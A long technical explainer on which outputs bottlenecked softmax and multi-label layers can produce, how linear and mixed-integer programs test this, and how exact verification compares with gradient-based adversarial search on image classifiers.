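Giving all weight vectors the same length guarantees every token a decision region, even in a layer with only two features. With a bottleneck, however, no choice of weights makes every ranking of the tokens possible, or every combination of labels in a classifier that assigns several labels to one input. This matters only if the application needs one of the impossible outputs. A linear program can still check whether an output is possible, one ranking or label set at a time.

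### Why some outputs must be missing

In a layer with two features and no biases, each pair of classes ties along a line through the origin. Four classes form six pairs, and the six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors. The ranking changes only at these lines, so the layer can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and training can only change which ones.

Biases shift the lines off the origin, which creates extra regions in the middle. Six lines can cut a plane into as many as 22 regions, but these six create at most 18, the figure that Grivas lists, because the lines for any three classes meet at one point. Where classes 1 and 2 tie and classes 2 and 3 tie, classes 1 and 3 must tie as well. Getting all 24 rankings requires a third feature.

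Label sets behave the same way. A multi-label classifier usually turns on each label whose logit is positive, independently of the other labels. Suppose it has three labels, with the weight vectors of classes 1, 2 and 3 in the five-class example: (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). At every x, one third of the first logit plus the other two logits equals zero, so the three logits can't all be positive or all be negative. The classifier therefore can't turn on all three labels or none. The other six label sets are reachable, meaning that some feature vector turns on exactly those labels.

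Grivas shows that such a classifier is equivalent to a softmax layer with one class for each of the 2ⁿ label sets, where the weight vector of a set is the sum of its labels' vectors. In the example, the empty set has the vector (0, 0) and the full set has (2, 0), and both lie inside the convex hull of the other six. In an ordinary softmax layer, a developer can make every class reachable by placing the n weight vectors on a circle. Here the n label vectors determine all 2ⁿ sums, so the developer can't place the sums independently.

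For n labels, d features and no biases, a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover gives the number of reachable label sets:

```
2 · [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + ... + C(n−1, d−1) ]
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula holds for all weights except special arrangements, which can only lower the count. With half as many features as labels, exactly half of the label sets are reachable. With far fewer features, almost none are. For example, with 8,921 labels and 100 features, about 10²³⁵ out of 10²⁶⁸⁵ label sets are reachable.

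### A program for label sets

To test one label set, Grivas writes y_i = 1 for each label that should be on and y_i = −1 for each label that should be off, and solves

```
maximise     r
subject to   −y_i (w_i·x) + r‖w_i‖ ≤ 0     for every label i
             −10,000 ≤ x_j ≤ 10,000         for every feature j
             r ≥ 10⁻⁸
```

This is the single-class program with each label's score compared to zero instead of to a rival's score. For the full set in the three-label example, adding one third of the first constraint to the sum of the other two cancels x and leaves 3.414r ≤ 0, so r can't be positive.

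The box is a hundred times wider than the one for tokens because the regions can be much smaller, and a wider box makes more of them large enough to exceed the solver's tolerance. The smallest tolerance Gurobi allows is 10⁻⁹, so Grivas set the threshold for r slightly above it.

Grivas trained classifiers on three datasets. MIMIC-III contains clinical notes from a single hospital with diagnosis and procedure codes, BioASQ contains abstracts of medical papers with subject headings, and OpenImages contains photographs with the names of the objects in them. A trainable projection between the encoder and the output layer let him vary the number of features d. For each d, he trained with three random seeds and checked every label set in the test data:

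| | MIMIC-III | BioASQ | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 8,921 | 20,000 | 8,933 |
| Most labels on one example | about 80 | 50 | about 50 |
| Label sets tested | 3,371 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reachable at d = 25 | 229 | 880 | 2,758 |
| Reachable at d = 50 | 1,515 | 6,498 | 8,439 |
| Reachable at d = 100 | 3,137 | 9,951 | 9,997 |
| Reachable at d = 200 | 3,370 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reachable at d = 400 | 3,371 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

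The figures are medians over the seeds. (For MIMIC-III, the thesis gives the last d as 400 in one place and 500 in another.)

At d = 100, the clinical model can't produce the full set of correct codes for 234 of the test documents, whatever its encoder outputs. Most of these documents have many codes. One has codes for septicemia, lymphosarcoma, anemia, influenza and cellulitis, among others. The unreachable sets are outputs that people wanted, unlike the garbled tokens in the Helsinki translation models. The model may still be able to produce a set that differs from the correct one by a single code.

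It is more surprising that the other 93% are reachable, because only about one in 10²⁴⁵⁰ of all label sets is reachable at d = 100, and a random set would almost certainly not be. Training evidently arranges the hyperplanes so that the reachable sets include those that resemble the training data. This makes the test results hard to extend to new data. If a hospital starts to see an unusual combination of diagnoses, it needs a label set unlike those in the training data. Even if all 3,371 old sets are reachable, that is little evidence that the new one is.

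The risk also depends on how wide the developer makes the layer. The original clinical encoder has 500 features, enough to reach every label set in the test. Some label sets can become unreachable when a developer narrows the layer to save memory or computation.

### Regions too small for the solver

Each added label cuts the d-dimensional feature space with another hyperplane, dividing the same space into more regions. Grivas calls this hyperplane overcrowding. A softmax layer over n classes has at most n decision regions, but with n labels the number of label-set regions grows roughly as n to the power d − 1. Some of these label-set regions can be too small for a solver to find.

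This hardly mattered in the ordinary layers. On BioASQ at d = 50, 6,483 of the 6,498 reachable sets had r above 1, which is a hundred million times the threshold. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If 8,921 hyperplanes through the origin have random orientations, a random corner of the box is typically about one unit from the nearest of them, so the region around that corner has an r of at least about 1. Much smaller regions come from nearly parallel hyperplanes.

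A layer that Grivas designed to make every set of up to k labels reachable has this property. It places the n labels evenly around a circle, with label i at angle t_i, and gives label i the weight vector (1, cos t_i, sin t_i, ..., cos kt_i, sin kt_i), up to scaling. These are the columns of a truncated Fourier transform. The logits are the heights of a wave at the n angles, and the encoder sets the wave's 2k + 1 coefficients. Grivas proves the guarantee by counting how often the signs can change around the circle, but one can also construct a suitable wave directly. The product of the terms 1 − cos(t − t_j) over the chosen labels j contains no frequency above k, equals zero at the chosen labels and is positive at all others. Subtracting this product from a small enough positive constant gives a wave that is positive at the chosen labels and negative at all others.

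The constant may have to be very small. With 8,921 labels, 1 − cos of a single step around the circle is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If an unwanted label sits between two chosen ones, the product at that label is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the constant must be smaller than that, while the wave reaches depths of about 4 elsewhere. Even with x stretched to the edge of the box, r stays well below 10⁻⁸.

Grivas therefore added d ordinary trainable features to the fixed ones. The guarantee still holds because the encoder can set the added features to zero. The added features also make the regions larger. With d = 25, the program found a region for a median of 9,995 of the 10,000 BioASQ sets. Of the few remaining sets, it reported one as infeasible, and Gurobi stopped on the others with an error about "unrecoverable numerical difficulties".

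The proof shows that all of these sets are reachable, since none has more than 50 labels. The "infeasible" result may be correct for the problem the solver received, which required an r of at least 10⁻⁸ inside a box. But anyone who took it as proof that the label set is impossible would be wrong, and more computing time wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

Whether the proof helps the deployed model is less clear. Grivas found that the label sets most models predict have regions with r above 100, and he considers regions with r below 1 unlikely to produce a prediction. Excluding those below 1 leaves the Fourier-based layer with d = 25 with 8,174 usable BioASQ sets instead of 9,995. He also argues that a region too small for the solver is too small for an encoder to hit, so the solver's errors do little harm in practice. If he is right, the threshold that matters is much higher than 10⁻⁸, and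 a count of reachable sets overstates how many a model can predict in practice.

The comparison with ordinary layers at d = 25 also needs care, because the Fourier-based layer has 101 fixed features in addition to its 25 trainable ones. An ordinary layer reaches 880 of the BioASQ sets with 25 features and 9,951 with 100. The Fourier-based layer mainly adds the guarantee for untested label sets.

### Rankings as a way to identify a model

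For a language model, the corresponding question is whether it can rank its tokens in a given order. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) uses the answer to identify models. A model with 400 features and 32,000 tokens can produce about 10²⁶⁰⁹ of the 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ possible rankings, so two different models are very unlikely to share a full ranking. Suppose somebody publishes weights and claims they come from a private model. If the provider reveals the private model's token rankings, an investigator can collect a few and test whether the published weights can produce them. If they can't, the claim is false.

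Let s_1, s_2 and so on be the tokens in the order of the ranking. For the first k places, the test looks for an x with

```
w_s1·x > w_s2·x > ... > w_sk·x      (k − 1 comparisons)
w_sk·x > w_j·x                      (for each of the other n − k tokens j)
```

The linear program has n − 1 comparisons for every k. When k = 1, these are the constraints for a single winning token, so the program for testing a ranking of 2,000 tokens is the same size as the program for testing one token.

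If a model can produce the first k places of a ranking, it can also produce any shorter part of it, starting from the top. A binary search can therefore find the smallest infeasible k, which Finlayson and colleagues call the feasibility boundary.

The five-class example has a ranking with a boundary of 2. Class 1 can come first, but class 2 can't come second behind it. That order would need all three of these leads to be positive:

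```
class 1 over class 2:     3x1 − x2
class 2 over class 4:    −x1 + 0.2x2
class 2 over class 3:     x1 + 2x2
```

Multiplying the three leads by 11, 35 and 2 and adding the results gives zero at every x, so no x makes all three leads positive. As with single classes, the multipliers are a certificate of this.

### One training step changes every full ranking

Finlayson and colleagues took 100 token rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small language model with 50,304 tokens and 512 features, and tested whether other sets of weights could produce them. They trained one copy of the model for one more step on a single document. No weight changed by more than 0.000122, but the updated model couldn't produce any of the 100 full rankings.

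The close spacing of the logits helps explain this. If 50,304 logits spread over a range of 30, neighbours in the ranking are only 0.0006 apart on average. Changing each of 512 weights by 0.0001 can move a logit by more than that, so many neighbouring tokens swap places. Changing x can undo some of the swaps, but x has only 512 adjustable numbers, and the full ranking requires 50,303 comparisons to hold.

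The updated model's boundary was still above 512, higher than that of any other 512-feature model in the test. For a version of Pythia 70M trained on similar data, half the rankings were infeasible at about k = 370. For random weights, the boundary was below 100.

The number of features, d, matters because of the comparisons among the top k tokens, which involve at most d difference vectors when k ≤ d + 1. Unless those vectors happen to be linearly dependent, some x produces any chosen set of leads, so every order of the k tokens is possible. Models that fail at smaller k do so because no x also keeps the remaining 50,000 tokens below the top k. Beyond d + 1 places, the order itself is a severe restriction, and only nearly identical weights satisfy it.

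The experiment also includes a test with a known answer, since the original checkpoint produced the rankings and can therefore produce them again. Yet the solver sometimes reported a boundary slightly below the full length. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to numerical precision. If the 50,304 logits fall at random over a range of 30, the closest pair is about 10⁻⁸ apart, which is near the limit of what solvers can resolve. The solver thus classified reachable rankings as unreachable. This is the more serious kind of error, because an investigator who relied on full rankings could wrongly conclude that genuine weights were fake. A shorter list avoids most of the problem, and a few hundred or a few thousand places are enough to tell most models apart.

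### Exact search at 100,000 tokens

The same paper gives the best current measure of how far exact search can scale. Olmo 3 8B has 100,352 tokens and 4,096 features, so each program has about 411 million coefficients, 13 times as many as for a typical translation model from the 2022 scan. Finlayson and colleagues solved each program in two to three minutes with MOSEK, a commercial solver, and a full binary search took about 30 minutes.

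In a test with one ranking from the base model, the boundary for Olmo 3 8B Instruct, which was trained further to follow instructions, was k = 2,481. The Instruct model can match the first 2,480 places of that ranking exactly, but not the first 2,481. The boundary may be quite different for other rankings.

The timing also gives an estimate for single tokens, because their programs are the same size. Solving one for each of Olmo's 100,352 tokens in sequence would take 140 to 210 days. An auditor would need the solver only for tokens on which reflection search fails, probably few or none. An interior-point step for Command-R would take about ten times as many multiplications as for Olmo, so a single program could take 20 to 30 minutes.

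All of this assumes that the weights are known. Finding weights that can produce a given collection of rankings is much harder. Finlayson and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast algorithm. In an experiment with 128 tokens and 64 features, they tried to fit new weights to rankings by gradient descent, which generally failed for more than 50 rankings. At 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting layers could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original layer. A developer who needs particular outputs therefore can't simply list them and compute suitable weights. The Fourier-based layer avoids this difficulty because its outputs follow a simple rule.

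### Which tokens can tie for first place

Several tokens can also share first place, a case between a single winner and a full ranking. After "the cat sat on the", a good model might give "mat", "floor" and "couch" equal probabilities. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* derives its requirement of 2k features for an even split among any k tokens from the conditions under which those tokens can tie. If exactly k tokens tie for the highest logit at x, scaling up x drives the probability of every other token towards zero and that of each tied token towards 1/k.

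In the five-class example, classes 1 and 2 both have a logit of 3 at the point (1, 3), but class 4 is ahead with 3.4. Classes 1 and 2 can never tie for first place, because they are opposite corners of the four-sided convex hull and only classes joined by an edge can tie. In general, a set of tokens can tie for first place exactly when some hyperplane touches the hull at their weight vectors and no others, so that they form a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional face. A shape is called k-neighbourly if every set of up to k corners forms a face. A tetrahedron is 2-neighbourly because an edge joins every pair of its corners, but a cube is not.

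With 2k features, one can build such a shape for any number of tokens. Give each token a different number t and the weight vector (t, t², ..., t^2k), so that its logit is a polynomial in t with the entries of x as coefficients. To make k chosen tokens tie, take the polynomial

−(t − t_1)² (t − t_2)² ... (t − t_k)²

which is zero at the chosen tokens and negative at all the others. Its constant term shifts every logit by the same amount, so the layer can leave it out. For example, let six tokens have t = 1 to 6 and let the second and fourth be the chosen ones. Then x = (96, −52, 12, −1), and the logits are 55, 64, 63, 64, 55 and 0.

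Ties can also be turned into rankings. If we add to x a small multiple of a vector at which the fourth token wins alone, the fourth token ranks first and the second token ranks second. Repeating this with ties among more tokens gives any order of the top k tokens. Grivas had already proposed that the Fourier-based layer without its constant feature can do this with 2k features.

Fewer than 2k features are not enough for every set of k tokens to tie for first place. If every set of k tokens could, so could every smaller set, because adding the feature vectors for two overlapping sets leaves only the shared tokens tied at the top. But Radon's theorem says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. When the points are the tokens' weight vectors, a point in the overlap is a weighted average of the vectors in either group. The corresponding weighted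 averages of the two groups' logits are therefore equal at every x, so neither group can lie entirely above the other. If the number of features d is below 2k, the smaller group has at most k tokens, and these can't tie for first place ahead of the rest.

This argument also confirms a conjecture in Grivas's thesis that no bottleneck with fewer than 2k features can produce every ranking of the top k tokens. A layer that produced every such ranking would have to score every group of up to k tokens above the rest. In the version for label sets, the layer has d features, so any d + 1 of its weight vectors satisfy a linear relation. Labels with positive coefficients can't all be on while those with negative coefficients are all off, or the other way round. If d is 2k or less, one of these two groups has at most k labels. Guaranteeing every set of up to k labels therefore takes at least 2k + 1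 features, which is exactly the number the Fourier-based layer uses.

The clinical codes, with up to 80 per document, therefore require 161 features. Counting regions would not have revealed this requirement. With d = 100 features, there are already about 10²³⁵ reachable label sets, far more than the about 10¹⁹⁷ sets of up to 80 codes, but no choice of weights makes all of those sets reachable.

Like the Fourier-based layer, the polynomial construction is sensitive to small errors in x. In the example, the third token trails the two winners by only 1 out of 64, and the gap shrinks very quickly with more tokens and larger ties. A real encoder can't produce x exactly, and a small error would break the tie or let another token win. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* proves that random weights tolerate such errors if the number of features is at least a constant times k·log(n/k),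 where n is the number of tokens. The tie is then approximate, with the probability split almost evenly.

With random weights, far fewer exact rankings are feasible than with the best arrangement. In simulations with 10,000 tokens and 100 features, Finlayson and colleagues found that the share of feasible rankings of the top k tokens fell from high to low between k = 9 and k = 16. A suitable arrangement of the same size can produce every ranking of the top 50. Godey and Artzi's conclusion that the bottleneck doesn't restrict greedy decoding in theory therefore doesn't extend to methods such as beam search, which also depend on the tokens ranked below the top one.

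### Precision, time and the number of outputs

The linear program runs into a different limit for each kind of output:

| Output | Time for one program | Outputs to check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token, Olmo 3 8B | 2–3 minutes | 100,352 | time, if the quick search fails often |
| Label set, BioASQ and similar | 6–54 seconds on one processor thread | far too many to list | number of outputs |
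| Full ranking, Pythia 70M | not reported | far too many to list | precision |
| First k places, Olmo 3 8B | 2–3 minutes | far too many to list | time and number of outputs |

Grivas reports that checking 10,000 label sets took between 20 minutes and three hours on 50 threads. At that speed, checking a whole test set is routine, and more hardware would make it faster. But no amount of hardware would let an auditor check all 10¹⁹⁷ sets of up to 80 clinical codes, so the auditor has to decide in advance which sets matter.

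Solving the linear program in exact fractions would remove the false reports of infeasibility, but it is much slower, and the extra regions it finds may be too small for the deployed model to use. An auditor would do better to choose the smallest r that would matter in practice, based on the size of the encoder's normal variation, and report a label set as unusable if its region is smaller than that. The solver can make this check reliably because the threshold is far above its rounding errors.

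## Image classifiers: searching through the whole network

To find an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, rather than just a feature vector, the search has to go through the encoder too. The encoder's layers multiply and add as the output layer does, but most also contain units that make the encoder nonlinear. The most common is the ReLU, which turns a number z into max(0, z), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero.

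A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If we know which units are on (z above zero) and which are off, the network is a linear function from pixels to logits, and the images with that on/off pattern fill a convex region with flat sides. A linear program can search that region completely. But each extra unit can double the number of patterns, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

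### A network with two hidden units

Consider images with only two pixels, p and q, each between 0 and 1, and an encoder with two ReLUs:

```
z1 = p + q − 1        x1 = max(0, z1)
z2 = q − p            x2 = max(0, z2)
```

The features x1 and x2 go into the output layer of the five-class example. If p runs horizontally and q vertically, the possible images form a square, and its diagonals cut it into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern. In each triangle, a linear program looks for the image that gives class 4 the largest lead over its strongest rival:

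| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Triangle | Features | Largest lead of class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | top | (p + q − 1, q − p) | 0.1, at (0.25, 1) |
| off | on | left | (0, q − p) | 0 |
| on | off | right | (p + q − 1, 0) | 0 |
| off | off | bottom | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the top triangle, these are the two leads that matter:

```
class 4 over class 1:   2 − 2.8p − 1.2q
class 4 over class 2:   1.2p + 0.8q − 1
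```

Adding 0.3 times the first lead to 0.7 times the second gives 0.2q − 0.1, which is at most 0.1. The smaller lead can't exceed this weighted average, and at (0.25, 1) both leads are exactly 0.1. In the other three triangles, class 4 can only tie, so it wins on about 3% of the square.

Class 3 is argmaxable at the output layer, where its decision region in feature space spans 130.6 degrees, but no image reaches that region. The features come from a ReLU, so they are never negative. Class 3's logit, −x1 − x2, is therefore never above zero, while class 1's logit, 3x1, is never below zero. Many image classifiers apply a ReLU just before the output layer, so an auditor who checks only the output layer of such a model should at least limit the features to values of zero or more.

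### Whole-number variables for the switches

Instead of writing out a linear program for each pattern, one can give the solver all the patterns at once. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one such unknown, a, for each ReLU. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

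```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
a = 0 or 1
```

When a = 0, the first and third lines force y to be zero, and the second then allows only inputs of zero or less. When a = 1, the second and fourth lines force y to equal z, and the first allows only inputs of zero or more. The remaining line in each case has no effect, because z is between l and u.

The limits l and u follow from the range of allowed pixel values. In the two-pixel network both units have limits of −1 and 1. If the limits show that a unit's input can't change sign, the unit is stable and needs no whole-number variable.

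To make a chosen class t win, we add one linear constraint for each rival class i, requiring t's logit to exceed i's by a small margin. Robustness tests usually check instead whether *any* wrong class can beat the correct one when each pixel changes by at most ε. Only one of several inequalities then has to hold, so the program needs extra integer variables or a separate search for each wrong class.

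A proof that no wrong class can win answers the question for every wrong class, but an image on which one wrong class wins doesn't show whether any other wrong class can win. A network may be safe from one particular mistake without being safe in general. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method called DeepSafe that looks for regions that are safe only with respect to one target class.

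### Why the problem is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, but anyone can check a solution quickly, here by running the network on the image.

The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turns cases of 3-SAT into such networks. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem: deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

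One way to build such a network is to let each input be a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the unit

max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Inputs such as 0.5 would allow cheating, so two more units per variable compute A − max(0, 2A − 1), which is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1. With c clauses and v variables this takes c + 2v hidden units, the same number as in the competition's networks. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle, so a fast method for every one-layer network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

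A proof that a class can't win needs at most d + 1 rival classes and their weights if it covers only the output layer. For a whole network, no one knows a form of proof that is always short, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

### Branch-and-bound

Solvers use branch-and-bound to avoid checking most of the patterns. They first relax the problem by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel network, this lets each y be anywhere from max(0, z) to (z + 1)/2. The relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program. It allows everything the real network can do and more, so its best lead is an upper limit on the true best lead.

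For class 3, solving the relaxation as a single linear program rules out all four patterns. The relaxed features still can't be negative, so class 3 still can't beat class 1.

For class 4 the relaxed lead is 0.133, so the solver has to branch by fixing one unit. With unit 1 off, the limit falls to 0 and the solver discards two patterns at once. With unit 1 on, the limit is 0.114, so the solver fixes unit 2 next. Turning unit 2 off gives a limit of 0 again, and turning it on gives the true answer of 0.1. This takes five linear programs, one more than listing the patterns, but in a network with 300 units, discarding a branch at the first split can remove half the patterns.

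Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, uses the same split. It first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs the units whose outputs are wrong. Splitting on a unit creates two new problems, one for each phase (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2019). Reluplex often doesn't need to split, because the limits it derives along the way show that a unit must be on or off. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) credits this for the successful verification of properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each.

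### Following the gradient

Heuristic searches skip the case analysis and follow the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise some quantity fastest. This suits images because pixel values, unlike tokens, vary continuously. The result depends on whether the search raises the logit of the chosen class or its lead over the highest-scoring other class.

In the two-pixel network, the image (0.6, 0.9) belongs to class 1. If we repeatedly raise class 4's logit, the search ends at (1, 1), where class 4's logit has risen from 0.74 to 1 but class 1's has risen from 1.5 to 3. If we raise class 4's lead instead, the search moves down and to the left, and class 4 wins after a move of about 0.25.

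Both searches fail when they start from (0.2, 0.6), an image of class 2 on which unit 1 is off. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, so the gradient doesn't show whether turning it on would help. Raising the logit leads to the corner (0, 1), where class 2 still wins. Raising the lead moves the image to (0.4, 0.4), where all the logits are zero and the gradient vanishes. Changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.14 would have been enough to make class 4 win.

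Raising the lead in small steps succeeds from every image in the top triangle and from none in the other three. A gradient search may therefore fail more because of where it starts than because of the network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a limit on how much each pixel may change. It starts at a random point in the box of permitted images around the original, takes a gradient step, moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. Suppose each pixel of (0.2, 0.6) may change by up to 0.2. A random start then reaches class 4 only if both units are on at that point, which is true in one eighth of the box. At least one of ten random starts succeeds about 74% of the time. If the limit is 0.15, barely more than the 0.14 required, only one start in 18 succeeds. A linear program for the top triangle finds an image that the network assigns to class 4 in either box.

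### DeepFool and reflection search

DeepFool is closer to the reflection search used on output layers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed it to measure how small a change fools an image classifier. At each step it treats the network as linear, finds the nearest boundary between the original class s and any other class, and moves the image there. As *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes it out, with v for the current image, f_i for the logit of class i and g_i for the gradient of f_i − f_s at v, one step is

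```
i = the class other than s with the smallest |f_i(v) − f_s(v)| / ‖g_i‖
v = v + |f_i(v) − f_s(v)| / ‖g_i‖² · g_i
```

Like DeepFool, reflection search moves perpendicular to a boundary between two classes, but its step factor is 2 instead of DeepFool's 1. DeepFool's step therefore ends on the boundary and needs a slight overshoot to break the tie.

The more important difference is that DeepFool aims to move an image out of the region of class s, while reflection search aims to move it into the region of class t. An image can leave a region by crossing just one of its boundaries, so for a linear classifier the smallest possible change is a single projection onto the nearest boundary, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. To enter a region, an image has to be on the right side of all n − 1 boundaries at once, so reflection search may need many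 steps even when the classifier is linear.

This is also why DeepFool can't target a chosen class. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), it can only ensure that the class changes, not which class the image ends up in. One could try to target class t by using reflection search's rule of always stepping across the boundary between t and the current winner. But the proof that reflection search terminates assumes fixed hyperplanes, and in a deep network the hyperplanes change whenever a unit switches on or off.

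From (0.6, 0.9), the nearest boundary is with class 4, at a distance of 0.249, and the next is with class 2, at 0.268. DeepFool reaches class 4's boundary in one step, but only because it is the closest. From (0.2, 0.6), DeepFool places the nearest boundary 0.283 away, at (0.4, 0.4). Class 4's region begins 0.194 away, but unit 1 is on there, so the linear approximation no longer holds. DeepFool is fast and effective in practice, but the distance it reports can be larger than the true minimum.

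### Exact search against PGD on handwritten digits

Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact search and PGD on the same classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They tested whether a classifier could assign a wrong class when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most ε. The exact search had up to 1,200 seconds per image on eight processor cores. The percentages below are shares of the test images, and the two "found" columns include images that the classifier got wrong without any change.

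| Network | ε | Wrong without change | PGD found | Exact search found | Unresolved | Mean time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 0 | 7.3 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 0 | 5.1 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 0 | 5.1 s |
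| Small convolutional, trained on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 0.07% | 99 s |
| One hidden layer, 500 units | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312 s |

The first four rows describe separate networks, each trained to resist changes up to its own ε. Among images that the classifier got right but that a permitted change could make it misclassify, PGD failed to find an adversarial image for 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4. The exact search found an adversarial image in every case where PGD did.

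PGD did worst on images for which the smallest successful change was close to ε, just as in the two-pixel network. Tjeng and colleagues explain that the closer this change is to ε, the smaller the part of the box from which PGD can start and follow the gradient to a successful image. They used one random start per image for this analysis, so more starts would have narrowed the gap. They also point out that a developer could exploit this weakness to train a network that looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

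A network's size was a poor guide to how long the search took. The small convolutional networks in the first and fifth rows both have 4,804 ReLUs, but the one in the fifth row took almost 40 times as long. It had an average of 546 unstable units per image, meaning units that could change sign within the box, compared with 121 for the network in the first row. The slowest network in the table has only 500 units, of which 298 were unstable.

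Tight limits on each unit were therefore crucial. For the first network, computing them took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds, and for over 95% of images the solver then didn't have to branch. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with a looser symmetric pair, −M and M, the mean time rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

They also searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen digit, using much smaller networks with two or three layers of 20 units. These searches ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. Incomplete methods, which only prove a lower bound on the size of that change, did poorly. When size was measured by the largest change to any pixel, their best bound was less than half the true value.

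### The scale of exact search in 2026

These results are now out of date. The best current measure of exact search is the annual verification competition, in which each tool tries to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 cases in its main track. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

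α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound too, but it doesn't usually solve a linear program for every branch. It carries linear upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer, which a graphics processor can do for many branches at once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple makes the contribution of exact search easier to see. It runs PGD, then makes one attempt at a proof without any branching:

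| Test set | Parameters per network | Time limit per case | Cases | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 54 | 47 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Certified training (photographs) | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 60 | 27 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

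On the two sets of photographs, PGD found as many counterexamples as the winning tool, so branch-and-bound was better only at proving images safe. Both tools may have missed some counterexamples, because 40 of the CIFAR-100 cases and 22 of the others remained open. The CIFAR-100 comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the test's designers had removed images that a simple bound could prove safe.

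The ACAS Xu row shows how much exact search has improved. Reluplex originally took from seconds to days on these networks and didn't finish every case. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases, each within two minutes. Progress on larger networks is slower. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 CIFAR-100 cases in 2025 and 160 in 2026, though the images may have differed.

Longer time limits still leave some cases unsolved. For the certified-training set, the designers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 cases with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 5% timed out. For one network, 14% did. All six networks had been trained to be provably robust, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but its test set has only 18 cases, with an average of 20 minutes each, and some of them allow only one pixel to change.

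False proofs are also still a problem. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 images as safe, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two must disagree on at least 19 images. This may be because one of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, the organisers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

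### Images that look like noise

All these tests search only near a real image. Without that restriction, finding an image for a chosen class is much easier, but the result may be unrecognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that networks trained on MNIST or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would assign to each class with high confidence. They used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter images and keep those that score best, and gradient ascent. Some of the resulting images looked like white noise, yet the networks gave them labels such as "lion" with 99.99% confidence.

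This confidence shows that the images lie some distance inside the edge of the region. For a class to reach 99.99% among the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet task, its logit must exceed every other class's by at least 9.2, and by 16 if the other logits are all equal.

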